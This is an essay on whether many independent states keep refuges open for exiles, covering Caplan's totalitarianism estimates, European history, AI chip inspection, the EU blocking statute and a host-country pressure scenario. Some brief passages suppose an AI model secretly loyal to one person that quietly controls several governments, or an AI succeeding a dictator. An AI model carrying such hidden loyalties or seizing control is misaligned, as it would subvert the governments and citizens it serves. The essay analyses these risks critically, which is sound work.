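Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died and new leaders took over. To last, a totalitarian regime therefore needs successors who will keep it totalitarian.

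Foreign rivals make it hard for a regime to keep its future leaders loyal. In extracts published by the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that a regime falls behind other countries if it shuts these leaders off from the world, but if it lets them learn from abroad, they discover that people live better elsewhere and lose faith in the system. A regime that ruled the whole world could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind, because it would have no rivals.

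In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, from an Econlib series on Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Caplan gives another reason why successors soften. Revolutions bring fanatics to power, but a settled regime attracts cautious careerists. He thinks Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, was mostly a careerist. By the time Gorbachev saw how dangerous his reforms were, only mass killing could have kept him in power, and he was too squeamish for that.

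This history only moderately supports the argument for many states. In a post for Econlib (2009), Caplan writes that strict policing and nuclear weapons could have kept Soviet communism going forever. Elsewhere on Econlib, he guesses that reform would have come without Gorbachev, but perhaps decades later. On his account, Western prosperity gave Soviet leaders a reason to change course but didn't force them to.

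Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. He had no data from which to calculate these figures, so they mainly show how much weight he puts on separate states. If these two cases were the only possible futures, his 5% estimate would imply about a one in five chance that the number of countries falls to one.

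He especially fears that people will create a world government to protect themselves from some other catastrophe. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), he asks those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by a careers advice charity, he recommends protecting individual liberty, publicising what totalitarian regimes have done, and opposing merging states into larger unions.

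80,000 Hours thinks 5% is far too high an estimate of the risk of a tyranny that never ends. Its later article, *Stable totalitarianism*, puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%, partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist. The low estimate therefore depends on there being other countries able to resist.

AI would weaken Caplan's mechanism even in a divided world. The dilemma he describes arises because a regime needs educated people to keep up with its rivals, and some of those people later come to power. If AI systems did the research, the regime could keep up without letting any human heir learn about life abroad. If an AI also took over when the dictator died, as the 80,000 Hours article suggests it could, there would be no human successor to become discouraged by comparing the regime with freer countries. The outside world could still admit people who escaped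 and restrain the regime's expansion, but it would be much less able to prompt change inside the regime.

### Dissenters in a divided Europe

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1742 that learning does best among neighbouring independent states that trade with one another. He thought small territories limit a ruler's power and foreigners are harder to impress than countrymen. As an example, he said French thinkers had accepted Descartes's physics too readily until other nations attacked it. He thought nobody in China had dared to challenge Confucius because the country was one vast empire with one language and one set of customs.

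The economic historian Joel Mokyr develops this idea in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Between 1500 and 1700, kings and churches often tried to silence unwelcome thinkers, but they rarely worked together, so an author could move or publish abroad. Thomas Hobbes left England for Paris in 1640 and wrote *Leviathan* there. The book offended both the French clergy and the exiled English court, and he went home. Mokyr stresses that division alone was not enough. Scholars across Europe also read Latin, exchanged letters and bought one another's books, so an author who changed countries kept his audience.

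In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the Stanford historian Walter Scheidel asks why no later ruler rebuilt the Roman Empire in Europe. He argues that the lack of a successor empire made the continent's later freedom and growth possible, because kings competing for soldiers, money and skilled people had to bargain for them. He acknowledges that Europe's division also brought centuries of war. The Thirty Years' War alone killed several million people.

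Refuge in another state protected the French Protestant Pierre Bayle but not his family. He moved to Rotterdam in 1681 and published attacks on religious persecution that he could not have printed in France. The French authorities could not reach him, so in 1685 they arrested his brother Jacob, who died in prison that November.

Division also produced much of the persecution that people fled. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each German prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and let subjects who disagreed sell their property and leave. Rival churches sometimes cooperated. In 1553 the Catholic authorities at Vienne, in France, tried the Spanish theologian Michael Servetus for heresy using letters supplied from Protestant Geneva. He escaped and went to Geneva, where he was burned.

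Historians who doubt the wider thesis point to places where division did not have the same results. India had many competing states for much of the eighteenth century but no industrial revolution. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that coal and American colonies put England ahead. Mokyr can answer that he considers division necessary but not sufficient. Most of this dispute is about why Europe became rich, so it has little bearing on whether exiles could find refuge. The evidence that division saved dissenters comes largely from individual lives, and historians know far more about the fugitives who went on to write books than about those no one took in.

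### When every state is a tyranny

A world can have several states and no freedom in any of them. According to the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the superstates "prop one another up" because permanent war keeps each government secure. Caplan, in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, agrees that totalitarian rulers survive by filling people's heads with fear of foreign enemies, which would make each tyranny useful to the others.

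Bryan Caplan argues that the world needs many centres of power. In the interview *Podcast Bryan Caplan on open borders, UBI, totalitarianism, AI*, he says a tyranny able to stifle all progress is "super unlikely" while power is widely spread, but a world government would make it at least a medium risk. He adds that three closed superstates would be nearly as bad as one, because none would have to fear falling behind.

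Tyrants have also sheltered one another's enemies, as Tsar Alexander did for Germaine de Staël, although a deal between the tyrants can end that shelter. The world is not close to universal tyranny. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates governments, counted 91 democracies in 2023, then 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024.

One free host can also matter when a neighbouring regime does not change. North Korea has nuclear weapons and blocks almost all foreign news, and Caplan thinks this may have made its dictatorship nearly immortal. Even so, about 34,000 North Koreans have reached South Korea, most of them through China, which sends back those it catches.

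### Hosts that fail together

Having many hosts helps most if they are unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 0.5 chance of closing to exiles, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays open is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999

or 99.9%. Now add a single event that would close all ten at once, and give it a probability of 0.6. At least one host stays open only if that event does not happen, so the chance falls to 0.4 × 0.999, or about 40%.

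| Number of hosts | No shared cause | Shared cause with probability 0.3 | Shared cause with probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 53% | 30% |
| 5 | 97% | 68% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 70% | 40% |

Going from ten hosts to twenty barely changes the last column, while halving the chance of the shared cause raises it from 40% to 70%. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any values. Once there are a handful of hosts, exiles benefit more from hosts that differ from each other than from a larger number of them.

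The leaders of Germany's banned Social Democratic Party set up their headquarters in exile in Prague in 1933, moved to Paris in 1938 because of German pressure on Czechoslovakia, and fled again when the German army took Paris in 1940. Some reached London, which remained a refuge because the German army could not cross the Channel. Even without an invasion, many countries can turn refugees away at the same time. In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian, in France, to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria. Nearly all expressed sympathy but declined to admit many more, because their governments feared unemployment, hostility at home, and attracting refugees whom other countries had turned away.

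AI could add new ways for many host states to fail as refuges at once. If ten governments ran their ministries on one company's systems, all ten could lose those systems on the same day. If they all installed a model that was secretly loyal to one person, that person might control all ten while they still looked independent.

### When one state pulls ahead

Separate states may not stay separate. During China's Warring States period, thinkers and advisers who displeased one court could try another. But between 230 and 221 BC, the state of Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another. Qi, the last to fall, had stayed neutral while the others fought. According to tradition, the new emperor ordered the burning of most privately held works of history and philosophy in 213 BC.

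Waltz and others expect states to unite against whichever of them is becoming too strong. European states eventually did this against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. But in a 2007 article, the political scientists William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues examined eight state systems over two thousand years and found so many failures to do so that they rejected it as a general law. States often hoped someone else would do the fighting, or joined the winner.

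If AI let one country outgrow the rest in the way Davidson describes, more independent countries would also mean more governments that might try it, and only one would have to succeed. A divided world does at least start with governments able to resist, unlike a unified one, but they would have to act early and agree on what to restrain. A joint limit on the largest AI projects might do this better than unrestricted competition. If it stopped every country from getting too far ahead, small host states could also still refuse their neighbours' demands.

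### Shelter for reckless developers

Refuges protect people whom a government wants to stop, and sometimes the government is right to stop them. Having many separate host states makes it more likely that a dissident will find refuge, but also that a reckless developer will. If each of ten countries independently had a 5% chance of tolerating a dangerous AI project banned elsewhere, the chance that at least one would tolerate it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

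Competition adds to the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that can each finish sooner by taking fewer safety precautions. They find that adding teams can increase the risk of disaster, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is the best-known argument that separate states may be too dangerous to keep in their present form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but nobody knows how to un-invent a technology either. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some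 of the world's billions of people would have used it, and cities might not have survived.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every state's cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation if they could.

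Bostrom discusses much stronger preventive policing and global governance as possible solutions. His most extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it finds something suspicious. No refuge could exist in such a world unless those in charge allowed it. Bostrom says these measures would have their own dangers, including despotism, and he does not claim that the benefits would outweigh them. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, its author argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment could deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. A reader replied that Bostrom would agree there are many possible solutions, and that he had only analysed the positions the essay attacked.

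### The case for a single authority

Defenders of world government reply to Kant that the alternative has become worse since he wrote in 1795, when a war between states could not kill everyone. Einstein argued in 1946 that a world government should have sole control of offensive weapons, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the novelist Martin Amis's remark that nuclear deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan". Separate states offer no refuge to people killed in a nuclear war, and a small yearly chance of one accumulates in the same way as Somin's small yearly chance of dictatorship. At 1% a year, it would also reach 63% in a century.

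Some theorists doubt that a world state would become a tyranny. Governments have often used foreign enemies to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney pointed out that a world government would have no foreign enemies and argued that it could be small, federal and limited. Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist, thinks that a world state is inevitable and could leave local politics and cultures alone as long as it prevented war.

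Deudney's argument about enemies is good, but tyrants have also made use of internal enemies. Stalin killed hundreds of thousands of his own citizens in 1937 and 1938, when the Soviet Union was at peace. A government created to prevent dangerous AI would have, from the start, a permanent emergency and a duty to search for hidden projects.

It is also unclear whether a tyranny would be safer. According to Bayesian Investor's review, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan's chapter claims that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. That advantage would help little with AI, where failing to see the danger in time could be fatal.

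Somin replies that states can solve shared problems without merging. The 1987 Montreal Protocol greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer, and its members remained sovereign. He adds that a few large powers can often do most of what is needed, because each knows the agreement will collapse if it cheats. This argument fits advanced AI better than many other problems, since so few countries have the necessary chips.

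### Inspecting chips without controlling people

Several recent proposals would limit AI worldwide without creating a world government. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, drafted a detailed agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation used to train a model. Members would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost very roughly half a million dollars, and allow it to be monitored.

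Such rules need not give anyone power over exiles. A dissident needs a flat, a telephone and a government that will leave her alone, not the thousands of chips and large supply of electricity needed to try to build the most powerful AI. An exile newspaper could run an open model for its translations on a few chips without registering them. A country that gave up the right to build superintelligence would keep its courts and asylum law.

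Inspectors might also be able to check what chips are doing without reading anybody's messages. In "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a compact fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would have to show inspectors a training history that matched the fingerprints, and governments would track chip sales so nobody could assemble an unmonitored stock. International nuclear inspectors already work somewhat like this, counting uranium and checking seals without the power to arrest anyone.

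The separation becomes harder to maintain as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the requirement would fall about 180-fold, and a training run that once took 3,000 chips would take about 17. Inspectors would have to visit small offices and universities to enforce the same limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore also prohibits research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. Unlike counting uranium, enforcing this ban would require finding out what people are working on.

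A research ban would also give regimes a new charge to bring against exiles. Many people fleeing a coup in the leading AI state would be engineers, and the new ruler could accuse any of them of illegal AI research, as governments now accuse critics of terrorism or money laundering. The 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking is a partial precedent for handling such cases. It requires a country that finds a suspect to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Under a similar rule for AI, a host could investigate an engineer seriously and still refuse to send her back.

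The inspectors could be a danger. In the 1990s the United States used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An entrenched government that belonged to an AI agreement might place its own agents among the inspectors and learn who was using computers in every host country. Narrow rules on what inspectors may collect would help, but a very powerful member could ignore them.

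Limits on chips can therefore coexist with many separate host states for some time, possibly long enough to make AI safer. The two come into conflict if dangerous AI becomes cheap enough for a small group to build. Supporters of separate states would then have to accept either a higher risk of catastrophe or surveillance so extensive that dissidents would have little freedom.

### Whether internal checks could replace exit

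If people decided they needed a single authority, they could still try to build refuges inside it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined something like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Many communities would live by their own rules, and a central authority with few other powers would protect everyone's right to move between them. People who left a community would still live under the central authority, so they would have no refuge from it.

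The United States had an arrangement of this kind before its Civil War. People who escaped from slavery could live in the free northern states until Congress passed a stronger fugitive slave law in 1850, which required federal officials to return them and punished anyone who helped them. Wisconsin's highest court declared the law unconstitutional in 1854, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1859. Thousands of Black Americans moved on to Canada, then under British rule, where slavery was illegal and American law did not apply.

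But the same union abolished slavery throughout the country in 1865, after its armies defeated the southern states. If those states had been recognised as a foreign country, the federal government would have had no legal authority to free anyone there. Strong central governments have sometimes rescued people from local tyrants, and if every ruler's borders were inviolable, many people would be left without help.

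Somin doubts that a federal constitution would restrain a world government for long. In the United States, Canada and Australia, central power has grown over time, often during emergencies. AI might make a constitution harder to break. The world government's soldiers and officials could be AI systems built to refuse unlawful orders, and a time limit like the one MacAskill and Hadshar propose for an AGI project could force the government to seek renewed consent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument that AI could preserve a dictator's wishes for a very long time applies equally to a bill of rights. But somebody would have to maintain the AI systems, and anyone who gained control of their updates could remove every check at once. A bad rule written into them at the start would last as long as a good one, and there would be no other country where people lived without it.

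Giving regions their own armed forces, data centres and AI systems would be a stronger safeguard, because none would depend on the centre's software and each could shelter people the others wanted to silence. Deudney has moved towards this view. He now considers a hierarchical world state impractical and prefers arrangements in which states bind and restrain one another, which would leave fugitives somewhere else to go.

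## What lets a host state refuse

Having many possible hosts does little for exiles if all of them would give in to the same demand. Whether a government can refuse depends on its laws, who runs its payment and computer systems, who defends it, and how much its voters will put up with.

### Asylum and extradition law

In November 2022, while Turkey was holding up Sweden's application to join NATO, Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan publicly asked Sweden to extradite Bülent Keneş, a Turkish newspaper editor living in Stockholm. Sweden's government badly wanted Turkey's consent, but the Swedish Supreme Court blocked the extradition in December, partly because Keneş was a refugee and partly because some of the accusations against him were political. Under Swedish law, ministers could not overrule the court.

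Both reasons rest on long-established rules. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids states to return refugees to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened for reasons such as their political opinions, a rule known as *non-refoulement*. A host may make an exception for someone it reasonably considers a danger to its security, but the 1984 UN Convention against Torture forbids returning anyone who would face torture, without exception. The rule against extraditing people for political offences is older. Belgium wrote it into law in 1833, and many extradition treaties later included it. States have since narrowed it, mainly by agreeing that terrorism does not count as a political offence.

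These rules still let a host make some concessions. The Refugee Convention places far fewer limits on sending a refugee to a third country where he would be safe. The European Convention on Human Rights also lets governments restrict the political activity of foreigners, so a host could let an exile stay but silence him. Sweden made some concessions when it rejected the asylum claim of a Kurdish man whom a Turkish court had convicted of belonging to an armed group, deported him, and tightened its terrorism laws. It joined NATO in March 2024 without handing over Keneş.

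An AI-dominant state could not overrule a Swedish judge, but it could press Sweden to change the law. A state can leave the Refugee Convention on a year's notice, and a parliament can amend an extradition law faster than that. Judges can therefore protect an exile only until legislators change the law, though the delay may give the exile time to find another country.

### The EU's blocking statute

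A court can stop a government from handing over an exile, but she also needs a bank that will keep her account open. In 1996 the European Union adopted a law meant for this problem, in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute, forbids people and companies in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American companies, from complying with any foreign law listed in its annex. Anyone who loses money because of a listed law can sue for damages. If the EU listed the executive order behind the sanctions on the International Criminal Court, a Dutch bank that closed a judge's account because of the order would be breaking European law.

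The statute has worked badly so far. Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* acknowledges that most European companies stopped doing business with Iran and Cuba rather than risk their American business. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by a Palestinian human rights group that the United States later sanctioned, says that member states have applied the statute rarely and inconsistently. It adds that since 2018 companies have been able to ask the Commission for permission to comply with American sanctions if refusing would seriously damage them.

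The penalties for breaking the statute are too small to change a large bank's decision. Suppose a bank earns €1 billion a year in the United States and sees a 1% chance of losing that income if it keeps a sanctioned judge as a customer. Its expected loss is €10 million a year, but the maximum German fine is €500,000. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO would have to obey both sets of rules, because their American operations are under American law.

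Lawsuits have helped a little. In 2021, after Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled an Iranian bank's phone contracts, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can end a contract without giving a reason, but that if the evidence suggests it was complying with American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise.

Social Europe expects the statute to work better for the court than it did for Iran, because a firm that supplies the court with meals or electricity may have no American business to lose. That is plausible, but such a firm still needs a bank, and the bank may refuse to process the court's payments.

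Before Donald Trump returned to office, Human Rights Watch (2024) asked the Commission to prepare the statute. Slovenia called for its use in June 2025, after the US sanctioned a Slovenian judge (JURIST's *EU officials reaffirm support for ICC in response to US sanctions*), and Spain did so in May 2026 (Middle East Eye's *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US sanctions on ICC*). When the US sanctioned the court itself that October, the Dutch foreign minister called the statute a "nuclear option" but asked the EU to get it ready, according to Voice of Vienna's *Europe Moves to Protect ICC From US Measures*. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wanted more consultation because she thought the EU would have only one chance to use it (UNN's *Kallas paused the confrontation with Trump over U.S. sanctions*, 2026). On 25 November the European Parliament voted 438 to 168 for a report urging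 the EU to update and activate the statute (The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure*, 2026).

By 4 December 2026 the Commission had not decided whether to activate the statute. Asked about it that day, Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath talked about diplomacy and a recent notice meant to help European companies keep serving the court, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. The Commission could add the American order without a vote, but Parliament and the member states would then have two months to object. It would therefore have to act by about 7 February 2027 to be sure the statute is in force when the main American licence expires on 7 April. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before that date.

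The statute would be even weaker against an AI-dominant state. A bank can survive without American customers, but if it needed American AI to assess loans or detect fraud, no realistic fine would make it risk losing access to that AI.

### Payments

Europe could reduce the pressure on its banks by building payment systems that do not rely on American companies. France and Germany have national card schemes, Cartes Bancaires and girocard, but the cards usually depend on Visa or Mastercard abroad. Wero, which a group of European banks launched in 2024, transfers money directly between bank accounts and is replacing iDEAL, the system most Dutch people use to pay online. In February 2026 its owners agreed to link it with similar services in southern Europe and the Nordic countries. IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap* (2026) recommends that people switch gradually,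 because American services are large, familiar and built into existing systems.

The most ambitious remedy is the digital euro, electronic cash issued by the European Central Bank. Nicolas Guillou, the sanctioned French judge, asked EU officials to speed up work on such alternatives (Justice Info's *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*). In October 2025 the central bank said it could start a pilot in 2027 and issue the currency in 2029 if the EU passed the necessary law in 2026. Most people would hold digital euros through commercial banks, which would still worry about their access to dollars. The Commission's draft law would partly address this by requiring each country to name a public body or post office to serve people without bank accounts. Many people would also use the currency through a phone app running on Apple's or Google's software.

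European ownership does not guarantee independence from the United States. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, is a Belgian company owned by banks around the world, yet it cut off several Iranian banks in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Amnesty International and the International Federation for Human Rights have therefore proposed letting the International Criminal Court open an account at the European Central Bank (ECB), and having publicly owned banks with little American business serve the court's officials (Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From 'Financial Strangulation' by Trump*). The United States would find it much harder to sanction the ECB than a commercial bank, but the ECB still relies on the US Federal Reserve for emergency dollars in a financial crisis.

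An exile's rent and groceries are the easiest things for a host to protect. The payments are small and in local currency, so a public bank could handle them even if the dominant state cut the country's large banks off from dollars, but this would not protect the host's exporters.

### Computing

A host state physically controls the machines in a national data centre, but it usually has to rely on American-designed chips made in Taiwan. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, all five sites together would have about a tenth of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. A government that controls chip exports could block replacements when the chips wear out. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would require exported chips to report their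 location. Nvidia says its chips contain no switch for disabling them remotely.

The term "sovereign cloud" covers both services owned by American companies and European-controlled services that run American software. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, run by staff in the EU and designed to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of Amazon, but its parent company still has to obey American orders. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French data to American authorities without France's consent. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres. The American government cannot give S3NS orders as easily, but it could stop Google from sending updates. S3NS could probably run for months without them, though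 with a growing number of unrepaired security flaws.

A host state that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs no permission from abroad to use it. An ageing model could serve a pension office for years, but it would protect exiles' phones less well each time hackers got a better model.

### The permanent periphery

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without their own frontier AI could lose nearly all their influence. Leicht assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American companies earn most of the profits, and that economic and military power go to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. American voters could then tax or regulate those companies, but people in countries without frontier AI could not, even though they would still face AI-equipped criminals and cheaper foreign competitors.

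He also expects access to become less equal. When Anthropic first released its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, the list included no companies or governments outside the United States, and the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend access. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start.

A head start is worth more when economies grow faster, as Davidson argues. A country two months ahead of an otherwise identical one would be about 6% richer if economies doubled every two years, and twice as rich if they doubled every two months. Leicht also thinks countries that rely on copying will struggle, because computing power is getting more expensive and Chinese companies seem to be moving away from publishing their models.

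Leicht opposes building a national AI industry behind trade barriers because companies forced to use worse AI would fall behind foreign rivals and need protection themselves, spreading the barriers to more of the economy. The country would have little to offer the AI leaders, who would have no use for a worse copy of their own AI. Governments are already moving toward such barriers. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed "Made in EU" preferences for public purchasing, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

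Leicht would instead have countries trade for access to American AI. American AI companies need sites and electricity for data centres, and a country could offer these in return for the same models that American customers get. He prefers contracts with the companies to treaties with Washington, since companies that had invested in a country would lobby against cutting it off. He also thinks countries should concentrate on things AI cannot easily replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips, and the factories and skilled workers needed to turn an AI's designs into robots or medicines. Germany, Italy and Japan have manufacturing experience, and India makes medicines on a large scale.

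Manufacturing gives a host bargaining power, because someone still has to build what AI designs. But many countries can make vials or gearboxes, so the leader can buy from whichever one causes it no trouble. A host is in a stronger position if it makes something nobody else can, and if it can buy AI from more than one country. At present the second seller would probably be China, so having one would help little if the host were sheltering Chinese dissidents.

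Leicht accepts that his strategy would mean deep technological dependence and some political submission. That might be acceptable in exchange for prosperity, and it could even help exiles from other regimes, because their hosts would have a powerful ally. But the countries that had followed his advice might be the least able to take in Americans fleeing an entrenched government in Washington. These hosts could seize American data centres on their soil, but an entrenched ruler might care less about losing them than today's companies do.

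### Middle powers acting together

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together, because those without a seat at the table would be "on the menu". Several proposals would apply this idea to AI.

The most expensive option is for states to build their own frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. He would ideally include the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea, which would together spend around 0.4% of their combined output each year. The project would need about three million advanced chips, which Washington could refuse to let Nvidia sell, and at first it would also need American AI for programming. Members might have to threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and memory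 in return. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, because finance ministries would be paying for something with no clear commercial return while risking American retaliation.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also recommends that middle powers pool their resources. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, recommends that they stop the race instead. Its coalition would ban superintelligence at home, restrict exports to countries that did not join, and grow until even the superpowers had more to lose by staying out than by joining. Like other joint limits on AI, this would help small hosts if it worked. But while the coalition was small, the superpowers could split it by offering a few members privileged access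 to AI.

The EU already has a more modest joint defence, the anti-coercion instrument, in force since late 2023. It lets the EU respond with tariffs and other restrictions when a foreign government uses trade or investment to force a policy on the EU or a member state. The European Parliament wants to use it to protect international courts. The procedure allows around four months just to examine a complaint, whereas an AI supplier can cut off a customer in minutes.

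### Defence and domestic politics

Many likely hosts depend on a stronger ally for intelligence, spare parts or nuclear protection. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. European countries have since begun to rearm, and NATO members agreed that June to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of national output by 2035. With their own satellites and weapons, European countries would be harder for an ally to punish by withdrawing help. But these would not stop an AI-dominant state from cutting off their software, because a cutoff offers no military target.

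A host government also depends on its own voters, who may lose jobs in a trade dispute over exiles who usually cannot vote. Ecuador's treatment of Julian Assange changed after a new president took office, although Assange was no more dangerous than before. Independent courts can help because they let ministers tell both the foreign government and their own voters that they don't control the decision. Eight Turkish soldiers flew to Greece by helicopter in July 2016, after a failed coup, and Turkey demanded them back. Greece's Supreme Court refused in January 2017. The soldiers stayed even after Turkey later suspended an agreement to take back migrants.

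Greece might have decided differently if Turkey had been able to shut down the Greek tax system. A host could prepare voters for such a threat by getting the main parties to agree on an asylum policy before there is a particular exile to argue about, and by setting aside money for businesses that suffer retaliation. Both measures cost little, but a dominant state could use persuasive AI to try to sway the same voters every day.

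### A host under pressure

Suppose a democracy of twenty million people buys most of its AI from one foreign company. The company's home government has become entrenched, and twelve of its opponents have formed a council in the democracy's capital. The home government asks the host to expel them and mentions that AI exports need a licence, implying that it could block them.

| Time after refusal | What the host could lose | What would limit the loss |
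|---|---|---|
| One day | The supplier's AI models, shared intelligence, and the bank cards and email of the council and of any official the regime sanctions | Spare computing with an open-weight model, local payment systems, intelligence from another ally |
| One month | Security updates, accounts at cautious banks, export orders | A second AI supplier, a public bank, compensation for exporters |
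| One year | New chips, spare parts for aircraft, foreign investment, perhaps the government's majority | Joint retaliation by allies, an export the regime cannot replace, agreement between the main parties |

The first day matters most, because the prime minister has to decide before the losses begin. If she believes that hospitals will stop working tomorrow, she may expel the council before any court can hear its case. The host can prevent this without a complete national AI industry. If hospitals, benefits, tax and the power grid account for 15% of the country's AI use, the host needs spare computing for that 15% and staff who have practised switching over.

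The spare computers also have to last until another remedy takes effect. If the host could run on them for three weeks but needed three months to move to a second supplier, it would probably give in during the fourth week. Joint retaliation that took eight months would come too late unless something else sustained the host until then. A government planning to shelter exiles should therefore look for the longest period its defences leave uncovered, which may not involve the threat it fears most.

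A competing AI supplier would do most to help the prime minister refuse, because the host would then face an expensive change of supplier instead of a possible national emergency. The next most useful thing would be an irreplaceable export. If the host makes a part that the regime's chip factories need, it can threaten to stop supplying that part the day the host's AI is cut off. Even without either, a court order would let her resist for a few weeks, but she could not hold out indefinitely if the economy was failing.

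She might also look for a compromise. The regime could settle for closing the council's office and stopping its broadcasts, and the host would then silence the council without expelling it. Or she could use the months her reserves gave her to arrange for another country to take all twelve. The regime would get the expulsion it asked for, but the council would still be free, provided another government was willing to face the same request.
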